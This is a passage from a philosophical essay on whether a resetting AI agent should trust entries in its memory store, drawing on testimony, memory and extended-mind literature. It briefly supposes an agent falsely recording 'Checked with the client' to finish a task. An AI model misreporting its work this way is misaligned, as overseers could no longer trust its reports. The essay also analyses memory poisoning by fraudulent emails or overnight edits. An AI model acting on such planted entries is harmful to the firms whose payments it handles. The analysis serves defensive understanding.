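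On Perrine's view, knowing more about testimony can raise the standard a hearer has to meet. A language model has learned a lot about fraud, forgery and honest error, so the lower standard he allows a four-year-old hardly applies to it. But its memory store isn't a radically new source either. An agent reading an unsigned entry is more like Sam when he finds the diary without having seen who dropped it. The text and its location are both of a familiar kind, and nothing suggests that the writer was unusual. This supports trusting the entry about the tests, but it gives less support to the payment entry because false payment instructions are familiar too.

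### What the agent has to go on

The agent has much more to go on than Sam has when he opens the alien's book. Lackey sorts a hearer's reasons for believing or doubting a report into those about the context, the kind of report and the kind of speaker. We are less critical at an astronomy lecture than at an astrology lecture, we believe people more readily about the time of day than about UFOs, and we trust accountants on taxes but not politicians on their opponents during a campaign. At the start of a session, the agent may have reasons of all three kinds.

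| What the agent may know | Support for the entry about the tests | Support for the payment entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Location:** the entry is in the folder that its instructions call its memory | Someone probably wrote it to help with this project | Someone probably wrote it to help with the firm's work, but may have been misinformed |
| **Write access:** only the agent and the firm's staff can write there | Excludes outsiders, who had little motive anyway | Excludes a fraudster typing it in, but not one whose email the agent copied |
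| **Format:** it looks like the entries around it | Slight evidence that the usual writer wrote it | Very little, since a copied falsehood would look the same |
| **Fit with the task:** it mentions things the agent can see are real | The project has tests and a root folder, and tests often depend on the folder | The client exists and an invoice is due, but a fraudster could know both |
| **How such files come about:** agents save what they have seen or read | The writer could have seen this by running the tests | The writer must have relied on a message or a call, which could have been fake |

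None of these reasons is strong alone, but together they make it likely that a competent writer had seen what the test entry describes. For the payment entry, they mostly support the claim that someone at the firm, or the agent itself, believed the client had approved account X, and are only weak evidence that the client had.

The agent also has to know these things independently of the entries. It can see an entry's location and format for itself, but it usually has to rely on the developer to tell it who can write to the folder. If the developer hasn't told it, the agent can't use restricted write access as a reason to trust an entry. An entry stating that only staff can edit the folder wouldn't help, since the agent would need a reason to trust that entry too.

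Pritchard (2004), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, suggests that we have some further reason to believe any testimony because someone took the trouble to give it. This is plausible when a busy bookkeeper stops to type a note. The reason is much weaker when an agent has a general instruction to save whatever might be useful, because saving takes it almost no trouble.

### Could a strict agent get any work done?

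Whether an agent can meet this requirement depends on how strict it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, a hearer's reasons for trusting testimony must not ultimately rest on testimony. A language model learned most of what it knows from text that people wrote, so the agent couldn't rely on its knowledge that tests often depend on the folder. Nor could it rely on the developer's description of the memory store. It could use only what its tools show it during the session, such as a list of files or a test result. It couldn't establish from these that the folder was its memory, let alone that the entries were reliable.

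People wouldn't do much better by this standard. As Pritchard points out, even our belief that the Earth is round rests on testimony. A standard that rules out this belief is too strict for anybody, so it gives an agent no special reason to distrust its notes.

Pritchard describes a more lenient local reductionism. The supporting reasons must be independent of the report in question, but they can come from other testimony. This lets the agent use its general knowledge, but it leads to a regress, since the supporting testimony needs support as well. One could stop the regress by letting beliefs from childhood stand without support and being strict only about later ones. An agent could treat what it learned in training the same way. Pritchard says, fairly, that this approach is really a restricted form of the default view. Fricker prefers to reject the demand that leads to the regress. She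 thinks it is a mistake to try to justify everything we have learned from others all at once, and that a hearer may assess each new report using what he already believes.

Under either of these milder standards, the agent can work roughly as a sensible new employee would. It is allowed to believe the entry about the tests and many others like it. It needs better evidence about the client before believing the payment entry, so one invoice is delayed until someone makes a phone call.

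It is harder to decide whether to trust entries that the agent can't quickly check. Suppose one reads, "We tried the other database and it was too slow." An earlier session probably wrote this, and nobody outside the firm would gain much by inventing it, but repeating the trial would take all day. A demanding reductionist might tell the agent to suspend judgement. Lackey's weaker requirement, that relying on the entry not be irrational, suits the case better because the agent has enough reason to meet it. The agent can also often act on an entry without believing it. If an entry gives the root folder as the place to run the tests, the agent can try there first, since it has to start somewhere.

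*A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony* (Christopoulos, 2019) makes the standard for trusting testimony depend on how much a mistake would matter. A hearer needs positive reasons only when the situation is "unfriendly". Friendliness is the perceived safety of believing divided by the hearer's stakes, where a belief is safer the less easily it could have been wrong. Someone at a bus stop who asks whether the bus has gone needs no further reasons to believe the answer, but someone hearing a life-changing diagnosis may well need them. By this standard, the agent can take the entry about the tests on trust, while the payment entry is less safe to believe and has higher stakes.

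However, Christopoulos defines stakes by what matters to the hearer, whether or not it ought to matter. An agent indifferent to the firm's money would then have low stakes, and could believe the payment entry more easily than a conscientious agent. Counting what the firm stands to lose would be better. Even so, stakes seem to bear more directly on what the agent should do than on what it should believe. Its evidence about account X is the same whether the invoice is for ten euros or ten thousand, but it has much more reason to call the client before paying the larger one.

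## Whether reading a note is remembering or being told

Reductionists and anti-reductionists both treat an entry as something the agent has been told. Someone might object that the agent is consulting its memory, and that people don't usually look for grounds before believing what they remember. If you learned from a timetable last week that the last train leaves at eleven, the timetable can still be your reason for believing it, even when you aren't thinking about the timetable. If reading a note is like this, whatever justified believing the entry about the tests in an earlier session might still justify believing it after the reset. If it is more like hearing a colleague's report, the agent needs its own basis for believing the entry, even if that is only a default right to trust.

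### Keeping reasons and passing them on

Barnett starts with a detective who studies his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later the detective tells the chief of police that Plum did it, without mentally reviewing the clues. Whether the detective is justified still seems to depend on how good the clues were. The chief doesn't know the clues, so whether he is justified seems to depend on what he knows about the detective.

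Tyler Burge and David Owens defend preservationism, the view that a remembered belief keeps the justification it had when it was formed, as the detective's belief seems to. On this view, memory can't add justification either, so if the clues were worthless, the detective's belief is no better justified after a year of remembering it.

On the transmission view, testimony passes justification from one person to another, as memory preserves it within one person. The chief's belief can be justified by the clues even though only the detective knows them. Owens and Frederick Schmitt hold this view. Barnett thinks it is also the most natural reading of Burge, although Burge wrote mainly about knowledge and his Acceptance Principle doesn't depend on this view.

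The transmission view would suit a resetting agent, because it would hardly matter whether reading a note is remembering or being told. Suppose Monday's session ran the tests from every folder and saw them pass only from the root. Those runs would justify Tuesday's session in believing the entry, although it knows nothing about them. The payment entry would rest only on an unchecked email. So the agent could be justified in believing one entry and not another even if it could see no difference between them, and Barnett finds this unacceptable.

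### Sherlock and Clouseau

In Barnett's Two Sources case, you hear one claim from Sherlock and an unrelated one from Clouseau. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons for what he says, while Clouseau is unreliable and has none. But nothing you know favours one over the other, and you believe them both.

A transmission theorist will want to say that you are justified in believing Sherlock but not Clouseau. Barnett takes calling a belief justified to be a kind of recommendation, so that you ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau. He then argues that this can't be right:

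1. If you ought not to believe Clouseau's claim, you ought to withhold belief from it. Once you have considered a claim, you either believe it or you don't.
2. You ought not to believe Sherlock's claim while withholding belief from Clouseau's. That would be flagrantly irrational, because you have no reason to treat them differently.
3. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. So it can't be true both that you ought to believe Sherlock and that you ought to withhold belief from Clouseau.
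4. So it can't be true that you ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau.

One could resist this by treating justification as permission, since two attitudes can each be permissible without being permissible together. If the weather evidence is ambiguous, perhaps you may believe that it will rain and that it will be cloudy, or withhold belief from both, but you can't sensibly believe it will rain while withholding belief about clouds. Barnett replies that this doesn't help the transmission theorist, who thinks withholding belief is the only justified response to Clouseau's claim, even when you believe Sherlock.

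A bolder response is to deny that justified beliefs have to be rational from the believer's own point of view. Sherlock's claim does have better support, and perhaps justification consists in that support. Barnett points out that transmission theorists usually don't go this far. They accept that a hearer loses her justification if she has strong reasons to distrust a speaker, even if the speaker is reliable, so they already think her point of view matters. He does grant that a speaker's reasons affect what a hearer can know. If Clouseau has no good reason for his claim, you normally won't know it is true even if it is.

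Both sides may be right about different questions. Suppose the agent reads the entry about the tests, which an earlier session checked carefully, and another that says "The client only accepts invoices as PDFs," which a different session made up because the last invoice happened to be a PDF. A developer with a full log can usefully call the first entry well founded and the second not. Like Lackey's verdict on lucky guesses, this distinction doesn't help an agent that has to decide without the log.

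Barnett's argument doesn't settle whether the agent should believe both entries or neither. He combines it with what he calls the naive theory of testimony, on which a hearer first learns only that the speaker said something, and then needs justification for thinking the speaker sincere and reliable. This justification could come from a track record, as Hume would want, or from a default entitlement. The argument also applies only to entries that look equally good to the agent. The agent can still treat the payment entry differently from the entry about the tests, because it can see that the payment entry would be much more useful to a thief.

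### The detective's old diary

Barnett accepts preservationism about ordinary memory, so he has to explain why his argument doesn't refute that too. In the case he calls Two Beliefs, you come to believe one thing on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you remember both conclusions. You also still remember your reasons, but you aren't thinking about them. Barnett says that only Monday's belief is justified. This time it isn't irrational to keep one belief and drop the other, because you could go over Tuesday's reasons and see that they were bad.

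In Two Entries, you write both conclusions and your reasons in a diary, then forget all of it. Years later you find the diary and read the two conclusions but not the reasons. You can't sensibly believe one conclusion and withhold belief from the other, because you have no more to go on than you had with Sherlock and Clouseau. Similarly, if the detective forgets the case and then reads in his old diary that Plum did it, he is in the chief's position and has to take his earlier self's word for it.

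Some people have suggested to Barnett that the important difference is responsibility. You can be blamed for your own bad reasoning but not for Clouseau's, so a belief you get from your own careless diary entry is unjustified. Barnett replies that this gives the wrong result in Two Entries. It may be your fault that one of the conclusions is baseless, but knowing this doesn't help you work out which one.

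Barnett's own explanation depends on how we would answer the question "Why do you believe that?" When the detective remembers that it was Plum, his reasons are still the clues, because he still knows them even when he isn't thinking about them. The chief's reason is that the detective said so. The detective with the diary had no belief about the murder until he read the entry, and the entry is his reason for the belief he then forms. Barnett adds that reasons can justify a belief only if the person holds it for those reasons. The clues can therefore justify the detective's belief while he remembers the case, but not after he has forgotten it and read the diary.

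If someone asks Tuesday's session why it believes the tests pass only from the root folder, the accurate answer is "Because there is a note about it in my memory folder." Answering "Because they fail everywhere else" would repeat the note as though the agent had seen the failures. The difference matters because the person asking may want to know whether anyone has run the tests lately.

Barnett's main opponents hold that ordinary memory is like a diary too. Descartes held a version of this view, and John Pollock defended a more recent one. Pollock observed that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. He thought that by the end of a long argument, your reason for the conclusion is mostly that you seem to remember having established the earlier steps. Barnett finds this implausible, because you can hold a philosophical view for the same reasons for years while hardly ever thinking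 about it.

He is probably right about people, but Pollock's description fits a resetting agent quite well, at least for what it has learned on the job. After a reset, the agent still has what it learned in training, which is more like ordinary memory, but it has only the entries from its work for the firm. Barnett also limits his defence of preservationism to cases where the person still has both the belief and the evidence for it. He expects difficult choices in harder cases, such as those where someone has forgotten the evidence. A resetting agent loses all the evidence it didn't write down.

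### When a guess becomes a note

On Barnett's view, the session that made up the rule about PDFs wasn't justified in believing it, but the next session, which finds the rule among dozens of sensible entries, may well be. This is odd because the agent seems to have gained a justified belief by writing down a guess and then forgetting that it was one.

Philosophers disagree about whether memory can create justification. Preservationists say it only keeps the justification a belief already had. Others, including Bernecker (2025) in *Remembering Memory*, say it can do more. Bernecker defines remembering by its causal connection to the past, not by knowledge or justification, and concludes that memory can produce justified beliefs from unjustified ones. Lackey gives a less radical example, in which someone sees something without paying attention and forms a belief about it only later, when a question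 prompts the memory. A preservationist can reply that the person had the justification all along and lacked only the belief.

Notes can do what memory does in Lackey's example. If Monday's session pastes the full output of a test run into the store without noticing a warning near the bottom, Tuesday's session can learn about the warning by reading the output, even though Monday's session never had a belief about it.

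The PDF rule is different because the store contains no evidence for it. If the next session is justified in believing the rule, it is because the rule appears in a store where most entries are correct, which is a reason the earlier session lacked. That reason is weak, and it gets weaker if the agent learns that many of its entries began as guesses. Repetition doesn't strengthen it. If a third session reads the rule and saves it again in different words, the store will contain two entries from one guess. An agent that counts them as two pieces of evidence will become more confident with every reset, even though no one has asked the client.

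Writing down the reasons prevents much of this. If the entry had read, "The client only accepts invoices as PDFs (guess, based on one invoice)," the next session could have given it the small weight it deserved. The reader still has to take the recorded reasons on trust, but if it reads them, it can judge how well they support the claim. In Two Entries, the reasons are in the diary all along, but they don't help the reader because she never turns to those pages.

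### Otto and his notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting notes as memory. In its example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He also hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

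Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because its contents guide his actions just as Inga's memories guide hers. The alternative is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum by looking. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could also say Inga at first believes only that the address is in her memory, and then consults it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing, and they think it is just as pointless for Otto because he uses his notebook so habitually.

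They don't think that everything a person could look up is something she believes. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

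Clark and Chalmers are less sure about past endorsement than about their other three conditions, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark lists only the other three. He explains that automatic endorsement means Otto should trust the notebook about as much as a clear memory, and shouldn't usually scrutinize it as he would other people's opinions.

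Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that the story makes Inga's memory too much like a notebook, when remembering may be better understood as something people do. Clark accepts that human memory is active, and that mood and later information affect how people reconstruct what they recall. But he thinks it is enough that a retrieved note guides Otto's reasoning and behaviour as a retrieved memory would.

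Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook works like a memory, but he accepts that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, reading it is epistemically like remembering. In Barnett's version of the story, a trusted source tells Otto the address on Monday, and Otto writes down both the address and who told him. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. Suppose he nevertheless believes on Tuesday that the museum is on 53rd Street. His reason can't be that the address is written in the notebook, because he hasn't looked. It would be strange if he believed it for no reason. So his reason must still be that the trusted source told him, and that should still be his reason on Wednesday, when he looks up the address without checking where he got it.

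### Could the store be part of the agent's mind?

A resetting agent resembles Otto in some ways. If it is instructed to check its memory folder before doing anything else, it rarely acts without consulting its notes. It can usually open them easily. A store so large that the agent often misses the relevant entry would be a doubtful case, because Clark and Chalmers are reluctant to say that someone believes a thing she struggles to retrieve and often can't.

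Past endorsement is harder to assess, because an agent that can't confirm who wrote an entry can't confirm that it ever endorsed it. But Clark and Chalmers require only that the endorsement took place, not that Otto can prove it. If Monday's session wrote the entry about the tests because it believed it, the entry meets the condition, even if Tuesday's session can't confirm this. Human memory is similar. Bernecker argues that people can't tell by reflection alone whether they are remembering something or only seem to be. A feeling of familiarity helps only if they have independent evidence that familiar-seeming memories are more often genuine.

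So an agent might be remembering when it reads one line and being told something when it reads the next, with no way to notice the change. Even if it could notice, the difference wouldn't be a good guide to which lines to trust. The payment entry meets the condition for remembering if Monday's session believed the fraudster's email and saved what it believed, but not if the bookkeeper typed in the same words after a call with the client.

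It is also unclear how far an agent endorses what it writes in its notes. Otto writes things down because he has learned them, but an agent with a general instruction to save useful information may copy a claim from an email without deciding whether it is true.

Suppose someone tampered with the store overnight, changing the client's real account, Y, to X. Clark and Chalmers ask what Otto believes if somebody has altered his notebook, and deliberately leave the question open. If past endorsement is necessary, the agent doesn't believe that the client uses account X until it reads the entry. If the other three conditions are enough, the altered entry is already part of the agent's mind, and whoever changed the file gave the agent a false belief while it wasn't running. That belief would not justify paying into account X. According to Barnett, a belief that reasons justify must be held for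 those reasons, and the agent never had a reason to believe that the client uses X.

His conditional is also of limited help to honest entries. Otto's reason survives because he wrote down his source and could look it up. Most entries are more like "The tests only pass when run from the root folder" and don't record how anyone found out. Even if the store is part of the agent's mind, the evidence is in neither the agent nor the store. The agent would then be like a person who remembers a conclusion but has forgotten why she believed it, which is one of the hard cases Barnett sets aside.

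### A notebook that others can edit

Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, objects that notebooks exist in a shared space where other people can sabotage them. As Clark reports the argument, a body's parts have evolved to cooperate, so signals between them should need less and less checking. But we have had to develop ways of guarding against deception from outside, because other creatures gain by hiding from us or misleading us. Otto has to perceive his notebook, so he is exposed to deception in a way that Inga isn't when she remembers.

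In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett gives a good example of what can go wrong. Reed warblers sometimes raise cuckoo chicks that have taken over their nests. Spurrett imagines a warbler that puts a marker in the nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick could get the warbler to make another trip by pushing a marker out of the nest, without needing to deceive it with louder begging.

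Clark and Chalmers had already replied to a simpler version of this worry: a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, but that mere possibility doesn't show that she has no beliefs. That is true, but someone is much more likely to corrupt Otto's diary than his brain, as Parsell (2005) observes in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*. When several people and programs can write to an agent's store, changes made by others are part of ordinary use.

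In his reply to Sterelny, Clark accepts that people can be manipulated through their senses and often double-check what they perceive for that reason, but he denies that they always do. Stage magicians succeed because their audiences don't check, and in experiments people often miss large changes in a film while attending to something else. Clark thinks that wherever people rely on their surroundings without checking, the surroundings might still count as part of the mind. He may well be right about what minds are, but his examples are of people being fooled, so they give an agent that handles payments little reason to rely on its notes without checking them.

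According to Spurrett, Sterelny later wrote that the danger is mostly confined to high-stakes, one-on-one dealings, such as somebody altering Otto's notebook to exploit him. Shared resources are safer because many people use different copies at unpredictable times. For example, it would be very hard to mislead one particular passenger by changing the maps in a subway. Spurrett replies that one false chart might be enough to wreck a ship, and he expects people to use any profitable method of manipulation they can discover. An agent's memory store is more like the ship's chart than the subway map, because there may be only one working copy and an attacker can often predict that the agent will read it at the start of the next session.

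Parsell argues that notes in a shared space need checking to stay reliable, but have to be endorsed automatically to count as part of the mind. He tries to defend the idea of the extended mind by arguing that the checks needn't take up the thinker's attention. They could be a by-product of how the brain processes information, or they could happen out in the world. Software could do this for an agent by verifying a signature on every entry and withholding any that fail, so that the agent can rely on the rest without checking them itself. This would catch an entry that someone changed from Y to X overnight, but not a falsehood that the agent had copied from an email and signed itself.

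So the agent can reasonably endorse some entries automatically, but doing the same for others in the same store would be reckless. It should scrutinize the payment entry, for example. By Clark's criterion, an entry the agent scrutinizes no longer works as its memory and is more like another person's opinion.

This makes it hard to justify trusting a note by calling it memory. On Clark's account, an entry counts as memory partly because the agent accepts it without scrutiny, so the agent can't then cite its status as memory to show that it needs no scrutiny. If Otto is right to trust his notebook, it is because he keeps it in his pocket and nobody else writes in it. The chief of police would want to know the same sort of facts about the detective.

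## Whether one's earlier self deserves more trust than a stranger

Suppose the developer checks the log on Tuesday and tells the agent that it wrote the entry about the tests itself on Monday, and that nobody has changed the file since. The agent remembers nothing of Monday's session, so it isn't obvious what it gains by learning who wrote the entry, even though people generally feel safer taking their own word than a stranger's.

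### Trusting oneself and trusting others

Nobody can show that their own mind is reliable without using it. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, gives Descartes as the notorious example. Descartes tried to prove that there is a God who wouldn't let us be wrong about things we can't doubt, but he had to rely on his own reasoning to do it. Foley argues that modern attempts to rule out widespread error fail in the same way, because they depend on intricate philosophical arguments that could be mistaken. So anyone who wants to have opinions must place some trust in their own faculties that they can't fully justify.

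Foley argues in *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2012) that our trust in ourselves extends to other people. Many of our opinions have come from others since early childhood. If those people were mostly unreliable, our own opinions would be too, so it would be inconsistent to trust ourselves but give them no initial trust. The argument suits a language model rather well, because it learned largely from text that people wrote.

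In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) also argues from consistency that relying only on oneself in forming beliefs is as indefensible as selfishness is in ethics. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks we must treat like cases alike, and other people's faculties are like ours. Trusting myself therefore commits me to "a presumption in favor of the belief of any other person".

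*Epistemic trust in oneself and others* rejects this kind of argument because we have to learn by observation whom to trust and when. The objection is strong where money is involved because a fraudster's faculties may work perfectly, which is also a problem for Burge's default.

Even if these arguments work, they don't show that an earlier self deserves more trust than a stranger. People can't avoid trusting their faculties, but only their current ones. Tuesday's session has no alternative to its own reading and reasoning, but it could ignore Monday's note and run the tests again. Monday's session therefore counts as one of the others, and any reason these arguments give for trusting it is also a reason to trust the bookkeeper.

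### Following through on a plan

An earlier self might have a better claim to trust than a stranger when the entry records a plan. Hinchman, in *Trust and Will*, thinks that someone who forms an intention invites her later self to trust it. Usually she accepts and just does what she decided to do. If she instead looked for evidence that she tends to decide well and acted on that, she would be treating herself almost as another person, which Hinchman calls self-alienation. She would still withdraw her trust if she found good evidence that she had decided badly.

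This is a sensible way to treat "Pay the March invoice on Friday", at least if the agent knows it made the plan. An agent that reopened every decision after every reset would get little done. But Hinchman allows that some self-mistrust may be appropriate when a lot is at stake, so the agent might still reconsider the plan before making a large payment.

He also describes how someone can doubt a plan even when nothing in it is wrong. Annie arrives to vote for the party she grew up supporting and overhears someone describe how hard it was to shake off a similar upbringing. She can't find a mistake in her reasoning, but she wonders whether she stopped thinking too soon and will regret having trusted herself. A session on Friday could have the same worry about Monday's plan. Every reason recorded with the plan may be correct, but Monday's session may have decided too quickly because it was running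 out of context.

However, Hinchman is describing someone who keeps her intention from forming it to acting on it. A resetting agent only reads that it once had an intention, which makes the plan more like advice or a promise. He thinks advice and promises invite trust too, and that one can reasonably accept a stranger's directions if there is no good evidence against them. So an agent might be entitled to trust a plan that it didn't write. Who wrote the plan matters less than whether they took responsibility for its being a good one, which a fraudster who types a plan into the store in the agent's name has not done.

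### The impartial view

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that one's earlier self has any special standing. He considers two cases that seem to show the opposite. Fickle Frank, a physicist, switches interpretations of quantum mechanics several times in one day without learning anything new. Physicists at a conference also hold a dozen different interpretations among them. Frank seems irrational and they don't, which suggests that people owe their earlier selves a consistency they don't owe each other. Hedden instead attributes the contrast to evidence, which differs among the physicists but stays the same for Frank all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they ought to agree too.

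Hedden's view combines two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that what you ought to believe now depends only on your present state of mind, not directly on what you believed at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about what you thought at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about what other people think. *Using reason, again and again*, MIT's profile of Hedden, compares past selves to teammates.

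Synchronicity is more disputed than Impartiality. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues that we can retain facts about the past as evidence, so we don't always have to infer them from how things seem now. He may be right about people, but Tuesday's session has nothing from Monday except what is in the store. Impartiality matters more here, and Podgorski (2016), who attacks Synchronicity, considers Impartiality well motivated.

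*Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality* (Christensen, 2000) supports impartiality with a thought experiment. You know a fair amount about fish, and you meet a professional ichthyologist. You have a device that scans both your brains, finds one claim about fish on which you disagree, and replaces your belief with hers. It seems reasonable to switch it on, even though you have no reason to suspect any particular belief of yours. It would be foolish to use it with someone who knew less than you. Christensen thinks it wouldn't matter whether you used it with someone exactly as well informed as you. But if beliefs deserved extra credit for being your own, you would have a reason to leave the device off in that case.

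Someone might feel that it is worse to give yourself a false belief than to leave an existing one uncorrected. Christensen replies that this is a different concern. Suppose the belief-changing device runs automatically unless you stop it. Anyone who objects only to actively changing beliefs should then let it run, even though they would lose a belief of their own.

People mostly rely on their own beliefs, but Christensen thinks this is because those are the beliefs available to them. Until a friend tells you what he thinks about the size of mackerel, you have only your own opinion to use. This is different from preferring your opinion because it is yours. Similarly, the agent consults its own folder because that is the one it can open.

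### When past and present disagree

Christensen and Foley disagree about what to do when your present beliefs conflict with those you hold at another time. In an earlier paper that Christensen discusses, Foley imagines a machine that tells you what you will believe in the future. On Foley's view, if you have no special information about how reliable that future belief is, it gives you some reason to agree, unless it conflicts with what you believe now. If it does, you should keep your present opinion, because your present self has to do the judging.

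The same reasoning seems to apply to past opinions. Suppose Monday's session estimated from a set of files that a job would take three hours, and Tuesday's session estimates five from the same files. Tuesday's session has no reason to think either was the better judge. It will stay at five if it gives its present opinion priority, but if it is impartial, it will give the two estimates equal weight and end up somewhere in between.

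Christensen's argument is more convincing. Tuesday's session does have to make the decision, but it can decide against its own opinion. Foley allows people to defer to a future self they consider more reliable, and they make that decision from their present point of view too. If they can do that, they can also give the two opinions equal weight.

### Reflection and forgetting

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people defer to their own future beliefs. Let P₀(H) be how probable you now think some claim H is, and P₁(H) how probable you will think it later. His reflection principle is:

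P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

Supposing that you will later give H a probability of n, you should give it n now. Hedden supports this principle with an example. Your blood test results are in an envelope on your desk, and someone tells you that reading them will make you optimistic about your health. It seems you should already be optimistic.

The principle fails when you expect to know less later. You can be fairly sure that in ten years you won't remember today's breakfast, but that gives you no reason to doubt that you are eating cereal now.

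Hedden also discusses Frank Arntzenius's story about two roads to Shangri La. A coin toss sends you either through the mountains or along the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as you arrive. If you go through the mountains, you should be practically certain of it while you are there. Your memory will still be accurate when you arrive, but you would have the same memory if you had come by the sea, so Hedden thinks your confidence should then drop to one half. You can foresee this drop on the way, so the reflection principle implies that you should doubt you are in the mountains even while you can see them.

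A resetting agent is in a similar position at the end of every session. Monday's session has just watched the tests fail outside the root folder, and it can predict that Tuesday's session will be less sure that they fail there. Monday's session shouldn't become less sure because of that prediction, but it should write down what it saw.

Hedden replaces reflection with a rule about experts, by which he means people you believe to be rational and to have strictly more evidence than you:

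P(H | an expert gives H probability n) = n

Here P(H) is how probable you think H is now. The expert can be your future self, a weather forecaster, or your past self. If you believe that ten years ago you thought you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were. Most people usually know more later than they did earlier, but a resetting agent often knew more in an earlier session than it does now, at least about what happened during that session.

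The rule applies to only some entries. If Tuesday's session has read a new email from the client, Monday's session no longer has strictly more evidence, so neither is an expert for the other. Tuesday's session also needs to know how confident Monday's session was, and most entries don't record that. Still, the rule explains why deferring to an earlier self is sometimes right and sometimes absurd. It depends on who has the evidence, and being an earlier self adds no further authority.

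Defenders of reflection have another argument, which is about money. Suppose you think E is as likely as not, and that H is 75% likely if E is true. But if you learn E, you will in fact think H only 65% likely. A bookmaker can exploit this with three bets:

- Today, you win $25 if E and H are both true, lose $75 if E is true and H is false, and get nothing if E is false.
- Also today, you win $5 if E is true and lose $5 if it isn't.
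- Tomorrow, if you have learned that E is true, you lose $35 if H is true and win $65 if it isn't.

Each bet looks fair when he offers it, so you will accept it if he adds a cent. Together the bets lose you $5, minus a cent or two, whatever happens. The same bets work against someone who violates reflection, if E is the claim that they will later think H 65% likely.

Hedden replies that a bookmaker can also guarantee a profit from two people who disagree, even if neither is irrational. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both prisoners choose sensibly and end up worse off. Both sessions may therefore be rational, but the same firm pays for their bets and would like them to coordinate. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, accept that there is no general rational pressure to be consistent over time, but argue that it exists in particular cases. Sessions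 that share a budget might be one such case.

### What the agent learns from being the author

On the impartial view, learning that it wrote an entry can help the agent a lot, in the same way as learning that a familiar colleague wrote it. Christensen can't remember how he learned that India has more people than the United States. He keeps the belief because he knows he went to school, reads newspapers and has family connections to India, and because people don't usually correct his geography. He contrasts this with a man who believes, out of wishful thinking, that his unborn child is a girl. That belief is just as much the man's own, but he has no reason to keep it.

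In the same way, an agent that knows it wrote the entry about the tests knows that the writer could run tests and was working for the same firm, and it knows what the writer meant by "root folder". If it knows it tends to write "only" after a single failure, it can discount the word. It may know much less about a stranger's abilities, aims and habits.

But what the agent knows about itself may be a reason to trust an entry less. If it knows that it saves claims from emails without checking them, learning that it wrote the payment entry should make it more cautious.

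Authorship doesn't guarantee honesty either. In Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), Leonard Shelby can't form new memories and hunts his wife's killer with the help of photographs, notes and tattoos. A man called Teddy tells him he has already taken his revenge. Leonard doesn't want to stop, so he records Teddy's licence plate as a clue to the killer, knowing he will soon forget why. He later trusts the clue and kills Teddy. The note is Leonard's own and nobody has altered it, but his earlier self wanted something his later self would not have agreed to. Similarly, an agent under pressure to finish a task in one session might write "Checked with the client" when it hasn't.

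People can also recognise a note as their own and still reject it. Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost the ability to form lasting memories after a brain infection in 1985. He filled his diary with announcements that he was now awake for the first time, and crossed out earlier ones. He could recognise his handwriting in them and still disown them. He was right that the earlier announcements were false, but each new one was false for the same reason. The repetition should have made him doubt the latest one, but his condition kept him from seeing this.

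### Shared mistakes

Wearing's diary is an extreme case of a more ordinary problem. A writer and a reader with the same weaknesses tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Hedden notes that matching reports that seem to come from two people usually count for less once you learn they came from one. He thinks this is because the reports probably have a common cause, like two entries based on the same guess. Reports from two different people can also have a common cause.

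Suppose the agent falls for one in ten forged emails. If the same forgeries fool it every time, a second session rereading the emails will catch none that the first missed. Suppose the bookkeeper falls for three in ten, but her mistakes are independent of the agent's. Then only three forgeries in a hundred will fool them both. Although she is worse at spotting forgeries than the agent, she is a much more useful second reader than another session of the agent would be.

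So the similarity that makes an earlier self easy to understand also makes it a poor check. When Tuesday's session reads the payment entry, finds the original email and is convinced by it again, it has hardly tested the entry.

### The same model, another author

The discussion so far has covered only entries written by an earlier session of the same agent. But several copies of one model can run at once under different instructions, and a newer version of a model can inherit an older version's notes. It isn't clear which of these writers the agent should regard as itself.

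Hedden argues that we can work out what someone ought to believe without settling who they are. He imagines a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman, but what Lefty ought to believe depends only on the evidence she has. Likewise, an agent doesn't need to settle whether the writer of a memory entry was the same agent. It can ask what the writer could do, what it was trying to do, and what it had seen, since these are what made authorship worth knowing.

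An entry's writer can share the reader's model without sharing its aims. Suppose the firm shares a memory store with a supplier, whose agent runs on the same model but has instructions to get the supplier's invoices paid quickly. An entry from that agent would have a familiar style and probably reflect familiar abilities, but because the writer has different aims, the reader should treat it much as it would treat a note from the supplier's sales staff. If the entry records a plan, the reader has even less reason to follow it, because the writer wasn't planning on the firm's behalf.

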